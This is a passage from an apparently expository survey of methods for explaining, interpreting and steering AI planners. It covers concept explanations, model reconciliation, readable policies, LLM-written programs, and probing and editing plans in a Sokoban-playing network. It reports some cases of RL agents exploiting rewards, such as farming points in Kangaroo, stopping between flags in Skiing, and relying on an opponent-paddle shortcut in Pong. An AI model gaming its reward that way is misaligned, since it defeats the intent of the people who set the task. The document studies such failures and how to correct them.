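Some foils work but cost more. In another version of the level, the player can push the box with the switch off, but each push then costs 10 instead of 1. The system looks for concepts that guarantee a high cost, using the lowest cost it has seen for an action $a$ in any state where the concepts $c$ are true:

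$$C_{\text{abs}}(c,a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : c \text{ is true in } s\,\}$$

Suppose the planner's route takes nine actions at a cost of 1 each, and the foil takes three steps and two pushes. The system can output the explanation that a push with the switch off costs at least 10, so the foil costs at least 23, compared with 9 for the plan. It starts with one concept per action and allows more only if the foil's minimum total doesn't yet exceed the plan's cost. The minimum cost of a push must hold for all states in the neighbourhood, so it will be wrong if the sampling missed a state where the push costs less.

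Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a key. One foil has the player walk left into a skull instead of jumping over it, and the explanation is that moving left requires no skull on the left. The researchers wrote ten concepts for each of two screens. For Sokoban, six graduate students supplied 25 concepts for the switch level, and seven others supplied 38 for a level where pushing from certain squares carries a high penalty. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, respectively. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the right concept in every case. The test favored the method, because the researchers chose the foils and made sure that the Montezuma concepts covered the failures.

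The confidence values were less consistent. They were 0.998 or higher for costs in Sokoban, but only about 0.5 for three of the four Montezuma answers and 0.86 for the other. The three low values belong to concepts that are true almost everywhere, such as the absence of a skull. The search had ruled out every other candidate, but this didn't raise the confidence in the remaining one because each concept is scored separately. An operator who withheld all answers below 0.9 would have withheld all four Montezuma answers, even though they were correct.

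In a survey, 19 of 20 people preferred an answer that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For costs, the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the answer with concepts, but the appendix gives 14, which would not be statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 people played the switch level themselves. After each failed push, one group read the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134, but the first group had in effect read the rule of the game. Participants also had no planner to understand, so the experiment measured how quickly they learned the task.

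### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Sreedharan and colleagues' method assumes the user knows none of the rules. More often, people already understand most of the task and need an explanation only of the part that makes the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation model reconciliation.

Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and sees the tucking as a wasted step. The user's model of the robot is wrong in three places. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. It is enough to tell the user about the tucked arm, because the robot's plan is then the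 cheapest one that works in the user's model too. In general, if $M_H$ is the user's model and $\pi$ is the robot's plan, the explanation is the smallest set of true corrections $E$ for which

$$C(\pi, M_H + E) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', M_H + E)$$

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book-length treatment of the subject, defines an explanation by the same condition.

The smallest explanation may stop working once the user learns more. If the user later finds out that driving requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for explanations that will still hold whatever the user learns later. For Fetch, this means telling the user both facts about the torso. There can also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*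 (2020) notes that users don't value them equally.

To find the smallest explanation, the program tries single corrections to the user's model, then pairs and so on, and plans again each time. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, the explanation needed only two or three corrections. But the search slows quickly as the number of differences grows. In the slowest test problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

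The method also requires a model of the user's beliefs, which Chakraborti and colleagues assumed was available. Users of assistive robots can't be expected to write all of their beliefs down. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's data, where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's model.

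*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu et al., 2022) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning agents, including model-free ones. In its example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer changes one rule of the environment, retrains the agent and checks whether it now does what the observer expected. Letting the taxi drive through walls makes no difference. When the explainer lets it drive without fuel, it goes straight to the passenger, so the observer probably didn't know the taxi had to refuel. The explainer needs to know only which actions the observer expected, not everything they believe. But it has to retrain the agent for every rule or combination of rules it tests, and someone has to describe the environment in terms the observer understands.

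### Behaving as people expect

A planner can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect, though it then performs somewhat worse. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in a user study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Their 27 participants commanded a simulated rescue robot in a damaged building and had only an outdated map. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Plans that looked best on the old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans averaged a cost of 8.5 and one correction. Even when a plan was the best one on their map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Those who saw corrections could usually tell whether a plan was the best available, but every plan in the game was workable, so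 the study didn't test whether people would notice an unworkable plan.

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, train a reinforcement learning agent to make this trade-off itself. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi \,\|\, p_H\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary return. In the second, $p_\pi$ is the probability of each course of events under the agent's policy, and $p_H$ is the probability a person would assign to it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to be less surprising.

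Nobody can write down $p_H$, so Gong and Zhang estimate it from simple questions. People see two clips of the agent and pick the one they would have expected more. From these choices the system learns a second reward, $u$, which is high for expected behaviour. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the sums of $u$ over the two clips, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is

$$\frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1}+e^{U_2}}$$

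With sums of 2 and 1, this is 73%. The agent then trains on its own reward plus $\lambda$ times $u$, along with two terms that favour randomness. The learned reward covers both what people believe about the world and what they would do in it, so the system doesn't have to separate the two.

The first tests used navigation tasks with simulated observers who believed that the robot slips on ice and copes well with sand. In tasks where sand only slowed the robot, it took the sandy route the observer expected, and its return fell from 93.3 to 92.4. In tasks where it could get stuck in sand, it drove over the ice instead.

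Gong and Zhang then used a driving simulator in which the car ahead brakes suddenly on a sleety day. Of 14 participants, 12 expected braking to work well, which it doesn't on a slippery road. An agent trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once, while one trained only on people's expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the other car. Gong and Zhang's agent braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, against 5.0 for the agent that changed lanes at once and 5.9 for the one that only braked. The ratings are few and cover a single situation, but they suggest that people will favour a familiar manoeuvre even when it is a poor one. The method also seems to have a disadvantage compared with model reconciliation, because a driver who watches the car brake as expected doesn't learn that braking works badly on sleet.

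Gong and Zhang tuned $\lambda$ by hand, and an operator can't tell directly from its value how much performance or safety the agent will give up. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) instead lets the operator set a minimum task reward and a maximum safety risk. The agent then behaves as predictably as it can within those limits.

### Justifying a plan and describing its cause

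Model reconciliation came from classical planning, where a program searches an explicit model for an optimal plan. Robotics researchers have studied how a robot can make its intentions clear through its movements, and policy summaries come from reinforcement learning. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an AAAI paper, that researchers in these fields should treat explanation as one problem. They find no method that is in principle limited to one field, and think that researchers in each field have concentrated on what seemed most pressing. For example, people who work on classical planning have paid little attention to how to present a plan with hundreds of steps, and there is very little work on model reconciliation in reinforcement learning. Researchers in all three fields also have to decide when an agent should explain itself and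 how it should explain a change of plan halfway through. Baier and colleagues call for a shared taxonomy as a next step.

The methods can probably move between fields, but an answer can mean something different after the move. If a classical planner rejects a route because its model gives that route a higher cost than the one it chose, then pointing out the higher cost comes close to describing how the planner decided. A trained network, however, may never have compared the two routes. The method of Sreedharan and colleagues doesn't examine the network, so it gives the same answer for any two planners that propose the same route, even if one looks ahead and the other relies on a rule of thumb. In their Sokoban tests, the researchers made the plans by playing the game themselves, so there was no network whose reasons the answers could have described.

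The saliency maps came from a network trained on the switch level with a small added penalty for leaving the switch off. That network could have learned to walk to the switch just to avoid the penalty, without learning that the switch affects the box. "The box can't move until the switch is on" would still be true and a good reason to take the detour, but it wouldn't be why the network took it. The confidence measure can't detect this, because a value of 0.9996 is the estimated probability that a rule holds in the task, whether or not the planner relies on it.

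Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their answers describe the agent's decisions only if the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task. If it doesn't, they warn, people could trust it more than it deserves. But they say the answers can also serve as what Pat Langley, a researcher on explainable agents, calls preference accounts. These justify one decision over another in terms of the task, regardless of how the agent reached it.

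This may be enough for the officer who has to approve the convoy's route. If the bridge really is closed, the ford is the better choice, even if the planner picked it for a bad reason. But an engineer who wants to know what the planner will do on a different map needs the cause, because a planner that was right by accident may be wrong there. The engineer could let the player push the box with the switch off and see whether the same network still makes the detour. The taxi experiment comes close to this test, but Finkelstein and colleagues retrain the agent after each change, so their result describes what training produces and may not hold for the original network. Developers can also try to make the justification match the cause by building a policy that uses named concepts to decide, but then they have to replace the planner they wanted to explain.

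## Building planners from parts that people can read

An explanation added to a finished planner may be wrong about how that planner decides. A planner that decides by steps people can read avoids this problem, because the steps that explain the decision also produce it. For example, an engineer who wanted to know why a Sokoban planner takes a detour to the switch could look up the rule it followed, which might be "when the box is locked and the switch is off, walk to the switch".

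The engineer could also use the rule to predict what the planner will do on an untried map, and could change one condition without touching the rest. A computer can sometimes check every case and prove that the planner never does a particular thing, but this check usually takes far too long for a large network. Together, these advantages are the strongest argument for replacing an opaque planner instead of explaining it.

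### From an image to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built readable agents for nine Atari games. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a policy to decide only on the basis of named concepts. Their agents, called successive concept bottleneck agents or SCoBots, have two of these in a row, one for objects and one for relations between objects. A decision takes three steps:

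1. An object detector $\omega$ turns the last few frames into a list of objects. Each object has a class, such as "ball", along with its present and previous positions, its size and its colour.
2. A relation extractor $\mu$ applies a set $F$ of fixed functions to the objects. These include the distance between two objects along each axis, speed and velocity. This step involves no learning, and each number it produces has a name.
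3. An action selector $\rho$ picks an action from these numbers.

The policy is the composition of the three:

$$\pi = \rho \circ \mu(\cdot, F) \circ \omega, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi(s) = \rho\big(\mu(\omega(s), F)\big)$$

Suppose that in Pong the detector finds the ball 100 pixels from the top of the screen and the agent's paddle 120 pixels from the top. The relation extractor computes a vertical distance of −20, and a rule such as "if the distance is below −5, move up" moves the paddle up. In a real example from Skiing, the agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

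The rules come from a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to the relations until it reaches an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and reward, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from the relations. They then copied it into a tree. A person can see why the agent acted by following the branch that applies to the current frame.

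The explanation depends on the object list being right. Delfosse and colleagues took their lists from OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects from the game's memory, so their agents didn't have to detect objects in the pixels. A planner that works from a camera would need a trained detector. If the detector mistook a shadow for a truck, a person reading the tree couldn't tell from the rules alone.

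### Removing a concept or rewarding it

A person can change what a SCoBots agent uses in four places:

- **Objects and properties.** Pong needs neither the score display nor the colours.
- **Relation functions.** Without colours, the function that names them can go too.
- **The objects a function applies to.** The agent can keep the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball but lose the distance between the two paddles.
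- **Actions.** The paddle in Pong only moves up and down, so the agent doesn't need every button on the controller.

This kind of pruning repaired the Pong agent. It had learned to position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle, which closely follows the ball, and it failed when the opponent was invisible. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list, which reduced the pairs of objects to measure from three to one, the agent's paddle and the ball. An agent trained on the shorter list could play whether or not the opponent was visible, by returning vertical shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

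The repair is convincing because the policy no longer receives the opponent's position, so the agent cannot go back to that shortcut. It could still find another one among the remaining concepts. The repair also required a new round of training, so it is closer to an easy redesign than to steering a finished planner.

A person can also reward a concept. If $\Gamma_t$ is the set of relations at time $t$, the extra reward is

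$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g \, g$$

where the person sets a weight $\alpha_g$ for each relation $g$. A weight of −0.01 on the distance between paddle and ball costs the agent 0.2 points when it is 20 pixels away. In Pong, a reward for staying near the ball meant that a beginning agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either.

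Delfosse and colleagues used the same tool to change an agent's goal in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The researchers added a reward of one point per pixel for moving left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones, plus a fifth of a point for each pixel climbed. With this reward the agent completed the level, which agents without it didn't.

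This reward helps the agent a lot because it contains the whole route, floor by floor. A programmer could also have calculated it for an agent that plays from pixels, but the pixel agents in the comparison trained without it. The experiment therefore shows that named objects make a corrective reward easy to write, but not whether the agent's own policy had to be readable for the correction to work.

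Such rewards are also easy to get wrong. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

### Copying a network into a tree or a program

The method that turned the SCoBots networks into trees is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The simplest way to copy a network would be to record its games and train a tree to pick the same actions. But the tree will make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to a situation that the network never got into, for which the tree has no examples. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree play too:

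1. The network plays a number of games, and the program records each state with the action the network chose.
2. The program gives each state $s$ a weight, which is the most that a wrong action there could cost: $\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
3. It draws a new set of examples in which states with a high weight appear more often, and trains a decision tree on them.
4. The tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, the program records the action that the network would have chosen, and adds these examples to the old ones.
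5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps the best tree.

The weight is almost the same as the score that Amir and Amir use to choose clips for a policy summary. With the Sokoban values given there, the tree would be trained on the first move about 44 times as often as on a step in an empty corridor, so it would use its limited number of branches where mistakes have serious consequences.

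Bastani and colleagues reported trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly from a list of object positions. They also found that trees copied with the weighting were about ten times smaller than trees copied without it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes this for the original Atari version of Pong, where trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weighting. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit, which is that the copy plays badly if no tree comes close to the network.

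A tree with hundreds of nodes is hard for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. They checked one that plays a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off three walls and the paddle guards the fourth side. The tree never loses if every ball that starts in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, and the ball moves in straight lines, so the claim can be written as a long list of linear inequalities. A standard solver found a counterexample, but the claim held once the researchers made the paddle slightly longer. The method needs the game's exact rules, so the researchers could not use it on the Atari version.

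Such a proof applies to the tree, not to the network it came from. If the team deploys the tree, both the proof and the explanation describe the planner in use. If the team deploys the network and uses the tree only to explain it, people have to check that the tree is faithful to the network, as they would with any other outside explanation.

Other methods copy a network into a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) train a network, then use it to guide a search through programs in a small, specialised language. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* instead works in rounds. Each round improves a policy that is part network and part program, then finds a program that imitates the result. The next round starts from that program. The final program can therefore be better than a copy of any single network.

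### Plans with named steps

A SCoBots tree makes the next action readable, but it doesn't contain a plan. In the Sokoban level, a tree might include the rule "go left if another box is against the bottom wall". This is a good reason for the first move, but the tree doesn't show the other 22 moves.

A hierarchical policy comes closer. Its high-level policy picks a subgoal, and its low-level policies choose the actions to reach it. In the Sokoban level, the subgoals might be "box A to the upper target" and "box B to the corner". Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, of which 12 aim to make the policy interpretable. In three of them, a planning program works out a sequence of named, symbolic actions, and the system uses reinforcement learning only to learn how to carry out each one. A person can then read the sequence in advance and object to a step.

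However, the names need checking, because a low-level policy may not learn what its designer intended. A policy trained under the name "secure the bridge" may have learned to drive up to the bridge and wait there.

Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, apply a related idea to military planning. They work at Charles River Analytics, a US research company that developed a type of policy called a neural program policy. An expert writes the skeleton of a program, and a neural network learns to make the choices that the expert left open. Four instructions connect the two. OBSERVE gives the network information, ACT has it make a choice, REWARD scores the result, and DONE marks the end of the task. An invented and simplified program for the convoy might look like this:

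```
OBSERVE state of the bridge, threat on each road, hours of daylight
road = ACT(main road, detour, ford)
if road is ford:
    time = ACT(cross now, wait for dark)
move the convoy
REWARD supplies delivered minus vehicles lost
DONE
```

This program allows only four courses of action: taking the main road, taking the detour, crossing the ford now, or crossing it after dark. A network that steered the convoy through 20 steps would have about a trillion possible courses. The skeleton also makes learning easier, because it is clearer which choice led to the reward when there are only one or two choices instead of 20.

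Planning staff can read the result because the choices have names they already use. The plan comes out as "take the ford, wait for dark", and the program also shows the alternatives. An officer who doesn't want the convoy in the water can have the ford deleted from the list, and no plan will include it. Officers can also have a third ACT line added for the option of an escort, but the network then has to learn that choice.

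The skeleton narrows the possible reasons why the network selected the ford, but it doesn't fully explain the choice, which still happens inside the network. The network receives only what the OBSERVE line contains, so in this program the weather can't have influenced the choice directly. The staff could also change one of the observations, such as the state of the bridge, and see whether the plan changes.

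This design conflicts somewhat with the reason for using AI. Harradon and colleagues point to systems that explore far more options than people can and find innovative strategies. A skeleton limits the network to combinations that the expert has allowed, so the convoy program can't propose splitting the convoy in two, even if that would be a good plan. The expert can add more choices, but each one makes the program longer to read and the network slower to train.

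Charles River Analytics has US Navy contracts for two systems that use neural program policies. The company says that in DISCERN, agents with a built-in hierarchy play the strategy game StarCraft II, and a separate model estimates the higher-level objective behind their behaviour and gives a confidence value. This estimate is less certain than a subgoal read directly from the program. The other system, PERCIVAL-MERLIN, is closer to the convoy example. According to the company, it should let commanders and analysts write down courses of action for their own side and the enemy's in a form that both people and computers can use, and then generate and evaluate new ones. These were research goals when the company announced the contract, so they are weak evidence of how well officers understand the plans.

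### Programs that language models write

Writing a skeleton takes an expert's time, and so does designing a specialised language for programs. The language also limits what the planner can do. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs directly from reward, notes that if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, the result may be readable but worse than it could be. Language models can avoid this limit by writing ordinary Python. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such work, including Code as Policies (2023), in which a language model combined ready-made robot movements into programs.

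In the newer work, the model also learns from how its programs perform. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a list of the objects in an Atari game, with their positions, sizes and velocities. The model writes a program that plays the game by choosing actions, then revises the program after seeing the score and a record of play. The method repeats this up to 20 times and keeps the best program.

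One early program for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and held still when it was within 8 pixels. The record showed that the paddle kept arriving late. In the next version, the model changed the target to

$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + 5\, v_{\text{ball}}$$

where $v_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's vertical speed in pixels per time step. If the ball is at height 100 and moving down by 3 pixels per step, the paddle now aims for 115. The model also reduced the margin from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18, and anyone who reads the two versions can see what changed. Most revisions were less successful. Over 360 games, 72% of the programs scored below the best one so far in their run.

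Separating a program's structure from its constants also gives an operator a way to steer it. Ahmed and colleagues tested three Flappy Bird programs under eight changes to the game's physics. Where a program failed, they kept its structure fixed and adjusted only its constants. In three of five such cases, the program could then play through the whole test again. Adjusting the constants could not restore play when gravity was reversed, because the program then needed different logic.

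The Pong program looks five steps ahead, but it isn't a full planner because the instructions to the language model ruled out search and simulation. Ahmed and colleagues think methods that plan with a world model may be better for tasks that need long foresight.

Their programs also start from a ready-made list of objects. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model only screenshots, so it had to write the image processing as well as the rules. For 2048, a puzzle game with numbered tiles, its first program read the board from small patches of the image and chose a move in about 5 milliseconds. Over 170 game tasks, the programs made 48% of the possible progress on average, compared with 31% for a small neural network that had learned to play other games and acted directly. The programs had an advantage, because each run counted the best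 of up to eight attempts. On 31 of the tasks, the same language model also played directly, and the programs beat it by only 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The results suggest that a policy can be written as code even when the input is raw images, although image-processing code may be much harder to follow than a rule about a ball.

Some systems divide the work in the same way as a neural program policy. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a language model coding agent, instead of an expert, writes the overall structure with gaps in it. A search program then fills the gaps by testing many small expressions. It replaces the neural network, so no part of the finished policy is a network.

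Whether people can understand such programs depends on how they are built. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write programs for repeated poker and repeated rock-paper-scissors. The best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds and calculates the expected value of a raise as

$$\text{EV} = p_{\text{fold}} \times \text{pot} + (1 - p_{\text{fold}}) \times \text{EV}_{\text{call}}$$

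where $\text{EV}_{\text{call}}$ is the expected gain or loss if the opponent calls. With a pot of 10 and a weak hand that would lose 6 on average after a call, a raise is worth −2.8 if the opponent folds 20% of the time and 8.4 if the opponent folds 90% of the time. A reader can predict from this one line that the program will bluff constantly against a player who always folds, and it does.

The best rock-paper-scissors program is much harder to predict. It runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the weight. It also has a part that guesses how the opponent is predicting the program. Each piece is readable and has comments, but nobody could work out the program's next move without running it. The comments also need checking, because they don't affect how the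 program runs and can describe a strategy that the code doesn't follow.

One remedy is to keep programs short. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, limits them to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, although deeper ones can perform better. It also uses a language model to describe a finished program in plain language. This description is again an explanation from outside the program, but a reader who doubts it can check it against the program line by line.

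## Reading and changing the plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

Replacing a network with readable rules or programs takes work, and the replacement may play worse. It may also be unnecessary, because a capable network may already hold its plan in a form that people can learn to read. A person could then see the network's planned moves dozens of steps ahead without affecting how well it plays. If the network acts on this plan, reading it reveals the cause of a decision, which a justification in terms of the task may miss.

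If people can read a network's plan, they may also be able to change it. If an officer objects to the ford, an operator could remove it while the network is still forming the plan, and the network would replan the rest of the route. This could work better than overriding a single action.

All of this depends on finding the plan among thousands of activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Researchers have come closest to doing this in a small network that plays Sokoban.

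### A memory in the shape of the board

Guez and colleagues named their network DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory that carries over from one time step to the next. In a ConvLSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The layer updates each square's numbers based on those of the square itself and the eight squares around it, using small grids of weights, called kernels, that are the same all over the board.

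Researchers have studied the DRC(3,3) version most. It has three of these layers and runs through all three three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. A layer keeps 32 numbers per square in its main memory, or 6,144 numbers across the three layers on an 8-by-8 board.

The kernels move information only one square at a time, although each layer also sends every square an average and a maximum over the whole board. A route across the board therefore has to grow over several steps of computation, and researchers can watch it form.

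This network has no built-in planning procedure, but it failed on only 1% of Guez and colleagues' test levels. After the same amount of training, a large network without memory failed on 4%, and an agent with an explicit model of the game failed on 16%.

### Reading a plan with linear probes

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) network, which solved 97.3% of new levels. To test whether it forms plans, they had to guess what a plan would look like inside it. They guessed that it would resemble a map with arrows on it, and chose two concepts that apply to each square:

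- **Agent approach direction** is the side from which the player will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". In the invented level with boxes A and B, the box push direction on box A's square would be "up" if the network planned the long route and "down" if it planned the short one.

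A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. For a square with activations $g$, the probe gives each value $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the value with the highest score. The list of 32 weights $w_k$ is a concept vector, and the probe learns one for each value. The correct answers came from 3,000 recorded games, in which the researchers could look up what happened next on every square.

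A probe can be accurate even if the network has no plan, by computing the answer from the positions of the boxes and walls. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the original description of each square. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 if the probe finds every arrow and adds no false ones. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes on the original description scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, and reached only about 0.4 even when they were also given the eight surrounding squares. The player's own movements were harder to read from the network, with scores of 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

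The researchers also tested whether the network keeps its plan as a list, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the player's action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the original board. The network therefore seems to hold a map of arrows without an explicit order. A person can follow the arrows along a single route, but where routes cross or several boxes still need to be moved, the map doesn't always show what the player will do first.

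### How the plan forms

Reading the probes after every tick shows how the plan develops. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have got round it to finish the push. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, although one of them couldn't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the arrows led the other box somewhere else. The level with boxes A and B has the same kind of conflict, since box B can only go to the corner.

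Routes tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several often grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient in puzzles like Sokoban because two short searches usually examine fewer states than one long one. Most planning agents with an explicit model search only forwards.

The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. They also ran broader tests with thinking steps, during which the player was held still at the start of a level while the network kept computing. Across 1,000 games with five thinking steps each, the arrows predicted the player's later moves steadily better over the five steps.

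Another test used levels where one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the plan has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push. A fixed rule against blocking corridors would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

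### Making the player take the long route

A probe can read information that the network holds but never uses. To find out whether the network acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added a concept vector to the activations of a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In one of their levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, which the player can reach by a short path or a long one. Normally the player takes the short path. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short path. They also added the vector for "down" to the first square of the long path until the player stepped onto that square.

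The effect on the probe's scores follows from the formula:

$$l'_j = w_j \cdot (g + w_{\text{down}}) = l_j + w_j \cdot w_{\text{down}}$$

Suppose the first square of the long path has a score of 4 for "never" and 1 for "down". If $w_{\text{down}} \cdot w_{\text{down}} = 5$ and $w_{\text{never}} \cdot w_{\text{down}} = -1$, adding $w_{\text{down}}$ to the square's activations raises the score for "down" to 6 and lowers the score for "never" to 3. The probe now predicts "down" on this square, but this follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the network did not use the concept. The evidence that the network uses it comes from the other squares and from the game. After four steps, the arrows led along the long path, although nobody had edited most of its squares, and the player took that path and completed the level.

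The researchers also used levels in which a box had a short and a long route to a target, and they edited the box arrows there. An edit counted as a success only if the player completed the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated each edit with random vectors of similar length. The success rates over 200 levels of each type were:

| Layer edited | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
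|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The concept vectors clearly worked better than random ones, but the random ones often worked too. Disturbing the squares of the short route may sometimes be enough to make the network avoid it. Results also varied widely between sets of random vectors. Each set of 200 levels contains only 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections.

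Multiplying the vector by a small number changed little, but with a large number the activations moved outside their normal range and the edit failed more often. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the player's routes than for the box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two differently and finds the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares.

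An operator would more likely want to correct a mistake than send the player on a detour. The researchers tried such a correction on 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, all of which the network fails without thinking steps. They edited the plan at the corridor entrance by adding the arrow for the player stepping in. When they added this arrow in the second layer, the network often pushed the box out of the way and completed the level. The edit didn't specify what to do with the box, so the network must have adjusted one part of its plan to fit another.

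### Edits on ordinary levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a separately trained DRC(3,3) network, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies. The network received an image of the board with one coloured pixel per square, so objects were nearly as easy to tell apart as in a symbolic grid. The probe for box pushes was at least 90% accurate even 50 steps ahead.

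Adding a concept vector was not precise enough to control the network on these levels. They therefore made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p$$

where $p$ is the concept vector. If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes.

Edits to the box arrows changed the next push as intended in 49.3% of cases, while edits to the player's arrows worked in 7.1%. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box to a position where it could never reach a target. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, counting a case as a success if the edit works for at least one alternative direction that doesn't obviously trap the box. By this measure, edits succeeded in 82.5% of cases for the box arrows and 20.7% for the player's arrows.

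These figures are far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reached for the player's routes. Bush and colleagues used levels that always had a second workable route, and they edited every square of the first one. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the arrow only where the box or player currently was, and they suspect that arrows on other squares conflicted with the edit. They also found that the network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. This helps if the edit was a mistake, but an operator with a good reason for a detour has to keep the edit in place.

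The probes also helped explain why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was unusually poor when these circles began, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at the same point in other games. It then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time to compute before making a push that can't be undone.

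### Path channels

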